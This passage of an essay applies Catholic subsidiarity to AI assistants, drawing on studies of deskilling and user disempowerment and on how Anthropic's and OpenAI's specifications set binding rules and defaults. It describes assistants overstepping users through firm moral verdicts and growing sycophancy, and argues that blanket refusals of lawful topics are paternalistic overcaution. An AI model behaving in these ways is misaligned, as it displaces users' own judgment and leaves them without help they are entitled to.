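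These grounds are mostly instrumental, as is his remark that the people closest to those in need understand them best. A well-run agency with good local knowledge could meet all these objections, and the case against the takeover would then fail the equal-result test. The intrinsic ground appears a few pages earlier. In paragraph 43 he writes that a person fulfils himself by using his intelligence and freedom, and that employees should be able in some sense to "work for themselves" even under other people's direction. In paragraph 41 he traces alienation to work organised without concern for whether the worker "grows or diminishes as a person". In light of these passages, the loss of human energies is a loss to the people who would have used them, as well as to those they would have helped.

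Catholics have disagreed ever since about whether paragraph 48 condemns welfare as such. American writers who favoured free markets, including Michael Novak and Richard John Neuhaus, welcomed the encyclical and read the paragraph as criticizing the welfare state in general. Others reply that John Paul II attacks only its abuses. The text better supports the second reading. In paragraph 49 he asks for social policies that give families adequate resources to bring up children and look after the old, and in paragraph 42 he rejects any capitalism that lacks a strong legal framework. But he also blames the defects on a mistaken idea of the state's tasks, a more basic fault than bad administration, and he names direct intervention as the cause.

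The paragraph is mainly about how the state helps, though both sides tend to argue about how much it spends. A child benefit lets a mother decide what her son needs, while an office that assigns him to a nursery decides for her. So does a much cheaper scheme that makes her justify every purchase. John Paul II's objection would barely apply to a generous state that worked mostly through benefits and grants.

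### Whether welfare states crowd out civic life

Social scientists call his prediction the *crowding-out hypothesis*, which holds that people do less for one another as the state does more. Wim van Oorschot and Wil Arts tested it in *The Social Capital of European Welfare States* (2005), using a large European survey that covered topics such as membership in associations and trust in others. They found little support for a general crowding-out effect. People in the Nordic countries, which have some of the most extensive welfare states in the world, are among the most likely to trust strangers and join associations.

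This doesn't prove that welfare spending is good for civic life, since people who already trust one another may find it easier to agree on high taxes. But if extensive welfare states reliably drained people's energy, we would expect civic life in Sweden and Denmark to be much weaker.

There is better evidence that people put the energy into other activities. Lester Salamon and Wojciech Sokolowski compared volunteering in 24 countries in 2001 and found that volunteers in the Nordic countries were concentrated in sport, culture and campaigning, and did less of the caring work that the state provides. It is quite common, then, for a parent who loses a playgroup to start a choir. This answers the personalist only if the two activities are interchangeable, and the survey data can't show whether they are.

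*Government Support and Charitable Donations* (de Wit and Bekkers 2017) combined the results of many studies of private giving. About two thirds of the estimates showed private giving falling as government support rose, and a third showed the reverse. In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar from the government cut private giving by 64 cents on average, while in studies of real donations it went with a rise of about 6 cents. A plausible explanation is that laboratory participants see the government's dollar go to the charity they were about to support, while donors outside the laboratory rarely know what a charity receives. People seem most likely to hold back when help visibly replaces what they were about to do. This bears on AI because an assistant that writes a mother's letter for her visibly replaces the letter she would have written.

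All of this research measures memberships, hours or money, so it would not detect a change like the town hall taking over the decisions at a playgroup where the same parents still come every week.

### Carrying the mechanism over to AI

The word *deskilling* comes from studies of factory work, where machines took over judgments that craftsmen used to make and later workers never learned to make them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argues that people acquire moral skills like other skills, through repeated practice in suitable situations. One of her examples is care. Someone who leaves a frail parent to a robot may miss chances to learn patience. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by a group of theologians and philosophers working with the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture, discusses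 the same problem and describes moral deskilling as the loss of skill in moral judgment through lack of practice.

John Paul II's mechanism can apply to the mother whose son was bitten. She asks an app whether she should expect an apology from the other family, and it gives her a verdict and a message to send. She no longer has to work out what she thinks, although the other mother will rightly hold her responsible for the message. After thirty such questions, she has missed thirty chances to notice what matters in a quarrel between neighbours. The next quarrel therefore seems harder to judge, so she asks again, and the company benefits from her more regular use.

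The step about responsibility is weaker here than in the original. When the town hall takes over, the parents lose the power to decide. The mother can ignore the verdict, so she keeps that power, though she may lose the habit of using it.

Mercer builds his reading of subsidiarity on this point, starting from what Leo XIV calls "inner freedom" in paragraph 146 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, on education. Leo XIV writes that fragmented knowledge makes it hard to see reality as a whole or ask deep questions about meaning, and that people need silence, study, reading and careful analysis to keep their inner freedom. Mercer argues that this formation always happens in individual persons and the communities they belong to. He concludes that subsidiarity can be an intellectual virtue, a settled habit of doing one's own share of the thinking, as well as a rule for institutions.

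The idea puts some of the responsibility on the user, which seems right, but Mercer's version is too strict. He wants responsibilities to move upwards only when necessary, and by that standard the mother ought not to consult an app, or even a parenting book, until she has failed without one. Wojtyła, however, expected people to need others' help in forming their consciences. Virtues also usually have a failing on each side, and the mother who insists on working everything out alone may be as far from the virtue as the one who never tries. In paragraph 146, Leo XIV warns only against losing time and attention for thought, and doesn't say that asking for help is a failing.

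### Where the comparison breaks down

A mother chooses to open an assistant app, whereas the town hall can impose its playgroup on her even if she voted against it, and tax her to pay for it. She can hardly say that anyone has overridden her standing to decide whether to use the app. The personalist can still object, because people can give up participation willingly. Some people also have less choice than she does, such as a boy whose school issues the app or a clerk whose manager now expects twice as many letters a day.

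She can also stop using the assistant, which is an advantage over a public service that has driven out its alternatives. But that advantage depends on whether she can still do the task herself and whether she would notice if she couldn't.

If an assistant draws up the rota, the parent who used to spend Sunday evening on it may spend that time with her children. If civic energy in the Nordic countries moved from care to choirs, the energy that an assistant frees may move too, and some of it may go to activities that form people more than making rotas does. Vallor includes *upskilling* in her title because she thinks technology could also help people develop moral skills. Whether assistants waste human energy therefore depends partly on what people do with the time they save.

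In one respect an AI assistant is more worrying than a welfare office, because it can take over more of a person's life. The office deals with a fixed list of needs during working hours, while a single assistant can, in one morning, take over someone's rota, a letter, a quarrel with their sister and the question of whether to forgive her. No public agency could come so close to leaving someone, in Finnis's phrase, "never more than a cog". Competition doesn't prevent this, because customers leave a service that wastes their money but have little reason to leave one that pleases them while it weakens them. A developer that holds back help for customers' own good also faces Quong's charge of paternalism.

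### What happens to skill when the help goes away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which followed nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Over four ninety-minute mathematics sessions, some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints but not the answers.

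Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with textbooks, but scored 17% worse on a later test without any help. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more of the practice problems, but their test scores only matched those of the textbook group. The pupils who scored worse after using the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, which weakens the assurance that users can always stop using it.

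The results support the idea that the form of help matters, as it does when the town hall chooses between a grant and a team of staff. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports a similar result from a mentoring scheme for disadvantaged pupils, where an AI that could discuss strategy but not supply answers supported the pupils' ability to manage their own learning. But these are children in lessons, and adults may properly require them to do things in a harder way.

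Adults who have a profession seem to respond in much the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, nearly all with more than three years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them, and were told to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

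Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of every participant and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How the programmer used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and then asked questions until the code made sense | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 22 minutes | 65% |
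| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone and handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix each error | 31 minutes | 24% |

The best scorers let the assistant write the code and then examined it, much as Wojtyła thought people could examine a norm that others had drafted. This is weak evidence, because there were only about four people to each pattern and they chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Shen and Tamkin credit the better scores of the group without the assistant to running into errors and having to fix them. The assistant was a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. Newer systems can carry out entire projects, which leaves a programmer even fewer errors to run into.

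*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar result with logic puzzles. People solved some puzzles unaided, then some with the option of asking a simulated AI, then more unaided. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who struggle with puzzles presumably ask more, which may explain why they did worse, so the effect of cost is more informative. It suggests that an assistant that costs almost nothing to consult will do much of people's thinking for them, even if they don't intend it to.

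All these people were learning something. The evidence on whether practitioners lose a skill they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. They compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 such examinations, and the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

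If the AI caused that, a few months of help lowered these doctors' success rate by about a fifth. But nobody assigned clinics at random, and the patients or the season may have differed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar system, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference well within chance. The seven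 less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss.

The Norwegian trial is also limited, because three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. Its margin of error is compatible with a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors, but hardly with one as large as the Polish average. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of only six doctors, even found that those who had trained with AI did better later. The evidence suggests that deskilling can happen to experts, but nobody knows yet how often it does.

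Results are also mixed for people who practise over several years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records bore a stronger sign of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests, which forbid AI. The study's explanation is that the contests select for people who use AI to add to their practice rather than to avoid it. Expecting an unaided test may also give people a reason to keep thinking, though parents face no such test.

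*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why larger studies haven't settled the matter. Companies that run AI systems can see how millions of people use the abilities they already have, but not whether they are acquiring new ones. Controlled experiments can measure that, but only on a small scale. The paper states explicitly that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning across society.

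Sometimes handing over work harms someone other than the person who hands it over. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes an experiment by Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools. The draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, has not yet passed peer review. Sungu thinks teachers used AI to replace their own work on lessons and homework and made very little effort to improve what it produced. If he is right, a personalist should worry first about the pupils and then about the teachers' self-realization.

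### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Loss of skill is an instrumental harm. It matters because the pupil will need algebra and the patient needs a doctor who can spot disease. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) came closer to measuring an intrinsic harm in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, where they studied whether people value making a decision even when it brings them no other benefit.

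In their experiment, one player had the right to decide about a project that affected both her and another player. She could keep the right or hand it to him, knowing that he might prefer a version of the project that suited him better. She also had to name the least effort from him that would make her willing to hand it over, the point at which she should have found the two options equally good. The experimenters then turned each option into a lottery with the same odds and the same payments to both players but no decision for anyone to make, and asked her how much money she would take in place of each.

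If a player cared only about the payments, the two sums should match, but for most participants they didn't. The lottery that came from handing over control was worth about 17% more on average than the one that came from keeping it, so players had been giving up money to stay in charge.

This laboratory experiment is very close to the equal-result test, and most people's choices supported the personalist. It also gives a rough unit for *d*, the worth of self-direction, which officials weighing a takeover have found so hard to measure. But it measures how much people want to decide, and Wojtyła didn't think that wanting something showed it was good for them. The players were also guarding against someone whose interests differed from theirs, in a game about money, and a father may feel differently about the rule on biting.

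The result doesn't predict that people will resist AI assistants either, since someone might pay a lot to keep the right to decide and still rarely use it.

### Asking a machine who is right

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025, and had language models read them to protect users' privacy. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, they mostly measured the potential for each of these.

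Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Severe delegation of moral judgment, as when a user trusts only the model's ethical guidance, was rarer, occurring in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would still have at least ten thousand such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

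In the moral cases, users asked whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them, or whether they had handled something correctly. The model gave firm verdicts on the people in their lives, and the users almost always accepted them. Users also tended to rate conversations with disempowering potential more highly than others. If developers train models on that kind of approval, they will reward the model for taking over from users, much like the growing public agencies John Paul II described.

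Sharma and colleagues found no case in which someone had demonstrably adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own. They stress that this proves little, because they could detect such a case only if the user realised it and said so in the same conversation. They did find about fifty conversations in which people regretted sending messages that the model had drafted for them to lovers, relatives or former partners. "It wasn't me," some wrote. These people felt that an act in their name had not been theirs, a complaint Wojtyła would have recognised. Many of the messages had also gone badly, so some of the regret must have been about the results.

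These researchers sound like personalists when they write that values are something "each person must discover for themselves", and that an AI that substitutes its judgments for the user's may disempower her even if it does so to help her. But their definition of disempowerment is more lenient than this suggests. They imagine someone too busy to write to the authorities about a plan to clear a forest, who asks an AI to do it. By their definition, she is disempowered if the comment misstates her view, but not if it states her view perfectly, even though she wrote none of it. A personalist who believes that people clarify what they care about by trying to say it would ask whether she had missed the chance to do that.

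They also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example of sailors who have satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the experiments on pupils, programmers and doctors. A doctor who finds fewer growths without the AI may be no less of a person for it. And a parent might pass any quiz on how to handle biting without ever having decided anything about it herself. If Wojtyła was right that people can know self-realization only from the inside, a test score can't show whether it has happened.

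### A trial of moral judgment

Moral judgment is the skill that matters most to the argument, but none of the experiments on skill tested it. They tested doing algebra, writing code, solving puzzles and detecting growths, which all have checkable right answers.

Researchers could test moral judgment with a trial like the one in Turkey. They might randomly assign parents of small children to one of three groups for six months. The first group would have an assistant that gives a verdict on any moral question and drafts any messages they need to send. The second would have an assistant that asks questions, sets out considerations on each side and gives its own opinion only at the end. The third would have no assistant. Before the trial, just after it and some months later, all the parents would work through unfamiliar cases alone, such as what to tell a friend whose child has been stealing.

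Scoring would be the difficult part, because giving marks for agreeing with the researchers would test obedience. Instead, assessors with very different moral and religious views, who didn't know which group each parent was in, could rate how many relevant considerations she noticed, whether she saw the matter from the other family's side, and whether her reasons supported her conclusion. Diaries could record whether she raised such questions with other parents or stopped.

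Such a trial would need to be much larger than the one with programmers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting a loss as large as the programmers' would take about 30 people per group. Detecting a loss of 0.3 standard deviations, which would still matter if it built up over the years, would take about 175 per group, or more than 500 parents in all. If whole playgroups were assigned together, so that parents could influence one another as they normally do, the trial would need even more parents.

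If judgment declined among the parents who received verdicts but not among those who received questions, that would be strong evidence of moral deskilling, and developers would know which kind of assistant to take care not to build. If judgment held up in every group, John Paul II's mechanism would look doubtful for assistants, as it does for welfare states. A personalist could still say that the parents who took verdicts had lived less of their own lives during those six months, but she would have to defend that claim as Wojtyła did, by asking them to look back and say whether the decisions had felt like theirs.

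## Changeable defaults and rules that users cannot change

The parents in that trial would use whatever assistant the researchers gave them. Outside it, a mother who is tired of her assistant's judgments about her neighbours can tell it to stop, and the personalist's complaint against the developer depends a good deal on whether that instruction works. Developers have to build in some leanings, but they can choose which ones other people may change. Two published documents show how Anthropic and OpenAI choose: Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated January 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Spec*, revised on 29 October 2026.

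### How Anthropic and OpenAI sort a model's behaviours

Within Anthropic's limits, users can adjust Claude only as far as the operator allows. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has much the same arrangement, though it calls operators "developers".

OpenAI explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that every policy in the document and every instruction the model receives has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Nobody outside the company can override a root-level rule. A user-level principle applies until the user explicitly overrides it, while hints in the conversation can override a guideline, which has the least authority.

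| Who can change it | Claude's constitution | *Model Spec* |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company (binding rule) | Never give serious help to an attack with biological weapons; never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power | Never help to make a bomb; never produce sexual content involving minors |
| The operator | Give Claude another name and personality; keep it to certain tasks | Have the model take a stated point of view; limit the subjects it covers |
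| The user | Ask for harsh feedback without the usual tact; ask it to stop suggesting professional help in talks about personal troubles, if there is no sign of danger | Ask to be "roasted", or mocked for fun; tell it to question impulsive orders of sweets |

The table oversimplifies, because much of what Claude does follows neither a binding rule nor a setting. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They think rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment might not hold up, or where people would exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Suppose a father asks for ways to make his son finish his dinner, and Claude leaves out one it considers too harsh. The father has no rule to look up or setting to switch off, so he can only argue, if he notices the omission. Askell and Carlsmith admit that judgment is harder to predict and check than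 a rule, and for the father it may have the same effect as a rule he can't read.

Anthropic made its main change of 2026 in January, when it replaced a list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasons. OpenAI made its main change in October. The blogger thezvi compared OpenAI's old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. However, controlling and reporting the side effects of the model's actions went from a root-level matter to a user-level principle. That seems right when the side effects fall on the user's own files or calendar, but when they fall on other people, one would expect users to be unable to change the rule.

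OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Its reason, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), is that the style of a reply should fit each user's language, culture and preferences.

In a passage of the October text that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI also says that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Its example is close to the mother's letter about biting. A user may later regret an angry email, so the model can raise this and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction that she will regret it as a decision she has already made. If OpenAI would hold the model back even when the prediction is correct, as it may well be, it has something like an intrinsic reason for leaving the decision with her. Both companies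 concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### Whether a default leaves the choice with the user

A default does not seem to be a takeover at all, because the user can change it. If it works as described, it also leaves her free to reject it, as Wojtyła asked.

People can also use settings to govern themselves. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes a user who has told the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model checks whether he wants to make an exception and places the order if he does, but it asks nothing when he orders cupcakes for his child's class. Thezvi would let people bind themselves more tightly. A personalist could accept either arrangement, since the resolution and the exception are both the user's own acts, though OpenAI's version makes him decide again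 when resisting is hard.

Most defaults, however, are not resolutions the user has made. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found that defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. Roughly, if half of a group would choose an option they had to ask for, about three quarters would end up with it if it were preselected. The effect varied widely and was larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

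An informal survey by the usability researcher Jared Spool suggests how easily software gives that impression. He asked several hundred Microsoft Word users, not a scientific sample, to send him their settings files, and fewer than 5% had changed anything. Word could save people's work automatically, but that function was off by default. Users he spoke to assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for this. According to Spool, nobody had made that decision, and a programmer had just filled the file with zeros.

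People follow defaults even in deeply personal decisions. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options in Advance Directives*, gave 132 seriously ill patients a form for recording what care they wanted near death. The researchers had already ticked the box for comfort on one version and the box for prolonging life on another, and had left a third blank. The share of patients who chose comfort was 77% on the first version, 43% on the second and 61% on the blank one. Each group had only about 44 patients, so these figures are rough, but a tick that anyone could cross out seems to have changed what many patients asked for. Halpern and colleagues concluded that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about this. If so, some of them had not yet made a decision, and the default settled the matter.

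A language model's leanings are harder to spot than a pre-ticked box. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or had no added leaning. People who talked to a leaning chatbot moved towards its side, even when their own party took the opposite one. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less. The experiment measured opinions soon after a short exchange, so the shift may fade, but it would have little time to do so in people who use an assistant every day.

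Instead of setting one default for everybody, developers could have the model adapt to each user based on what she has told it before, but this can also make the model more likely to agree with her. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models behaved with and without them. Models tended to agree with users more when given this context, though the effect varied from model to model. The increases were largest when the model had a stored profile of the user. A user who gets more agreement because of her profile has not asked for it, and the developer has not deliberately chosen it either.

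OpenAI's October text has a rule against this. If a user has mentioned being a committed Democrat, the model should still report both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless he explicitly asks for a partisan account. According to Clubic, OpenAI doesn't want users to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. The personalist has a further reason to like the rule, because it leaves the user to ask for a partisan account himself instead of having the model infer that he wants one.

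A default leaves a choice with the user only if she knows about it, can change it easily, and the change lasts. For the few questions that matter most, the developer or operator can set no default and ask the user instead. An advice app could ask new parents whether they want opinions on discipline or only questions to think about. It couldn't ask about everything, because a parent faced with thirty questions before she gets any help will accept whatever option is highlighted.

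### When a binding rule protects people's choices

This does not mean that developers should make everything changeable. If each user could change the rule on bombs, he would have power over his neighbours, and they would lose a choice.

Other binding rules protect the user from the operator. Claude's constitution lets operators restrict how far Claude helps users, but not turn it against them. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These rules keep users able to decide for themselves. A user can't judge how much to rely on advice about her marriage if she thinks a person wrote it. Such a rule takes away one of the operator's ways of controlling her, but controlling her was never a task of his own in the sense that Pius XI had in mind.

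Some of the fixed priorities are harder to classify. Askell and Carlsmith put not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other ethical commitments for now, because training is imperfect and people must be able to find and correct a model's mistakes. This protects the conditions for everyone's agency, since a leaning that nobody can correct is worse than one that only a few people can. But those few people mostly work for Anthropic. The human-rights lawyer Yuval Shany, in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises the constitution's transparency but points out that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. A rule that protects a company's reputation may be legitimate, just as a shop may refuse to stock a product, but the company shouldn't justify it on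 the same grounds as rules that protect people from harm.

Binding rules are hardest to justify when they settle a contested question for adults who could settle it themselves. Askell and Carlsmith say they want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which is a good standard for these cases. A woman might want help planning a long religious fast, for example. She bears the risk, and she takes it because of her faith. If the developer has ruled out all such help, it has decided for her how much physical risk her devotion justifies, a question that she, her doctor and her congregation are better placed to answer. Some people who ask about fasting have eating disorders, and the model can't see who is typing. That is a strong reason for a cautious default, under which the model asks about her health and explains the dangers before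 it helps, but a weaker reason for a refusal that nothing she says can lift.

Another, more practical reason to have few rules of this kind is that a model may draw the wrong lesson about itself from being trained to follow them. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They worry that Claude would learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and would apply this lesson in other conversations.

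### A hospice and its assistant

Suppose a Catholic hospice runs an assistant for patients' families in a country where assisted dying is lawful. The son and daughter of a woman dying there use it at night, when the nurses are busy. The developer, the hospice and the family are three levels. The developer could take over decisions from the hospice, and the hospice could take them over from the family.

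The son asks how much of his mother's morphine would end her life without the nurses noticing. She hasn't asked to die. The model refuses, under a rule that neither he nor the hospice can change. The rule overrides the son, but it doesn't take a decision away from him, because the life is his mother's. It also takes nothing from the hospice, which would have forbidden the same thing. So the rule is help, in the old sense of *subsidium*. It would stop being help if the developer drew it so widely that the model refused to discuss morphine at all. That would get in the way of the hospice's daily work, which includes telling frightened relatives what a normal dose does.

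The daughter asks what her mother may lawfully choose. The options include stopping treatment, which Catholic teaching accepts when the treatment has become burdensome or out of proportion to its benefits, and assisted dying, which it rejects. If the developer has forbidden its models to discuss assisted dying anywhere, that rule is a takeover. It overrides the daughter, her mother and the hospice, whose chaplain might want the assistant to explain both the law and the Church's objection. A developer may reasonably require the model to watch for despair and respond with care, but refusing to discuss a lawful choice protects no third party and leaves the family less able to think about it.

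The developer could make the opposite rule and require every assistant to present assisted dying alongside the other options. The daughter might be grateful, but the rule would override the hospice, whose founders set it up to care for the dying in a particular way. A company has no more right to change that purpose than the town hall had to decide whether the playgroup says grace. A legislature might require hospices to give the information after a public debate in which they took part, but a company that imposes the requirement through its model has held no such debate.

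It is better to make frank discussion the default and let the hospice switch it off. The developer then overrides nobody, though the hospice may be taking over from the family. If the mother chose the place for its faith, the restriction belongs to a community she joined. If she is there because it had the only free bed within forty miles, the hospice is deciding for her what her daughter may find out. Claude's binding minimum helps here, because the assistant must at least say that it can't discuss the subject, so the daughter knows to ask elsewhere. This overrides the hospice only by requiring that one sentence. Some religious carers would resent even that. Doctors in Ontario went to court rather than refer patients to a colleague willing to provide assisted dying, and lost on appeal in 2019. But admitting that a subject is off limits is a much smaller demand than a referral.

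Anthropic's rules for the businesses that use its models add another limit. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* (2026) reports that when Claude gives recommendations affecting someone's health, a qualified person must be able to review them, and the person concerned must know that an AI was involved. Anthropic already had these requirements and reworded them in a policy that applies from 12 November 2026. They override the hospice's choices about how to organise its work, and would stop it from leaving families to deal with the software alone. A personalist should count this as help too, though a small hospice with one night nurse might call it a burden.

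The mother is too ill to type, so she has no settings of her own. If she wanted an assisted death and her children didn't, an assistant that served its users faithfully could help the children talk her out of it. The children are the users, but that doesn't make the decision theirs, and the hospice should tell the assistant so.

Tone is the easiest case. Suppose the model is brisk and cheerful by default, and the hospice asks for a quieter manner with an occasional offer of prayer. The daughter, who left the Church years ago, asks it to leave out the prayers. If her request works, tone is a true default and nobody is overridden. If the hospice locks the tone, it overrides her, though the matter is about as serious as the crucifix on the wall. But tone can also imply a judgment. An assistant that keeps calling her mother a fighter may push the family towards more treatment, much as a ticked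 box influenced the choices of Halpern's patients, and the staff would have to notice this before they could change it.

### Rules that communities write for themselves

So far the hospice has only adjusted somebody else's product. Some people think that under subsidiarity communities should go further and tune their own tools. In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) tested how widely people share this reading. They interviewed eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. Each received a short handout on six Catholic principles and a list of design ideas for language models, and said which ideas they would use to build a system that respected each principle.

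For subsidiarity, six of the eight engineers and six of the eight theologians chose "power in the parameters", which means letting people adjust how the model works. One engineer said it would "empower smaller communities to leverage the tools better". No more than two engineers chose any other idea, but five theologians also chose "rights reinforcement", which means building respect for human rights into the model for everyone. One theologian said he didn't see subsidiarity "simply as a value of decentralization", because some ethical values have to hold for the entire system. The theologians thus wanted both adjustable settings and some binding rules, which is close to what the two companies say they are building.

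Sixteen people are too few to show what either profession thinks, and they were choosing from a list that other researchers had drawn up to embody these principles. A historian of Catholic social teaching, whom the researchers interviewed by mistake, linked almost none of the ideas to any principle. Still, when asked about the life and dignity of the person, only one theologian and one engineer chose adjustable parameters, while all eight theologians chose rights reinforcement and a design that keeps the model from passing for human. Participants readily connected tuning a tool with the standing of communities, but hardly at all with the dignity of the person who tunes it. This is awkward for the personalist, whose argument from self-realization needs both connections.

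Walter Scheirer, one of the researchers, writes in National Catholic Reporter that truly open AI systems would let a parent switch off a model's ability to do a child's homework. He also reports that the Vatican-linked group that wrote on moral deskilling suggested a chatbot could decline to guide users who ask it to make decisions about their personal relationships. A woman who sets her own assistant to decline in this way is doing what the man with the sweets did. But if a company did it to every adult customer, Quong would call it paternalistic, and the customers would have no more say than before.

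In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges messages entirely by rules its users supply. OpenAI developed it with ROOST, a non-profit that builds free tools for online safety. A group gives the model a policy in plain language and a message to check, and the model judges whether the message breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. The group can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Members of the hospice's forum for the bereaved, for example, might debate their rules and agree that people may rage at God there but may not offer prayers to anyone who hasn't asked for them.

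The members would still be letting the model apply their rule, and so make some of the decisions. The policy can't settle in advance whether a bitter message about a dead father is grief or cruelty to his widow, just as the rule on biting couldn't settle when the child had calmed down. The members keep that decision only if somebody reads the model's reasoning and sometimes overrules the model.

Users can change more in openly released models, because anyone with the skill can download and retrain them. The hospice could give such a model its own account of a good death. It could also remove the refusal that stopped the son, and the son could do the same if he knew how. Nearly every binding rule therefore becomes a default for people with technical skill, but stays fixed for everyone else. The law, or whoever runs the service, then has to protect third parties.

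Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up their copyright in these documents, so a diocese could copy either one and rewrite it. The new text would have no effect until someone used it to instruct or train a model, and few dioceses could do that alone. Scheirer mentions Longbeard, a Catholic company that builds AI in line with the Church's teaching. A diocese that hired such a firm would replace a distant developer with one that shares its faith, which is worth having. But the families in the hospice would still have no say in the assistant's values unless the diocese had asked them to help write the text.

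## Who judges what users and communities can decide

When a diocese writes its own rules for an AI hospice assistant, the developer has already decided which questions the diocese can settle, and the diocese must then decide which questions patients' families can settle for themselves. Each applies the competence condition by judging what the body below it is able to do, and neither has to ask anyone else whether it has judged correctly.

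Most disputes are about this condition. Officials usually claim that people can't cope, and rarely claim the right to take over something people do well. If people can't cope even with help, the presumption in favour of the lower body no longer holds. When the town hall wants to take over the playgroup, the argument will be about first-aid certificates and a day when nobody was watching the door. If the town hall also decides who wins that argument, it sets the limits of its own power, which is what subsidiarity was meant to prevent.

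### The town hall, the parents or an inspector

The town hall is in some ways qualified to judge, because its staff have seen many playgroups and will have to answer for any accident. But they may see these parents for only an hour a year, and the town hall takes over the playgroup if they find the parents incompetent, so it has an interest in that finding.

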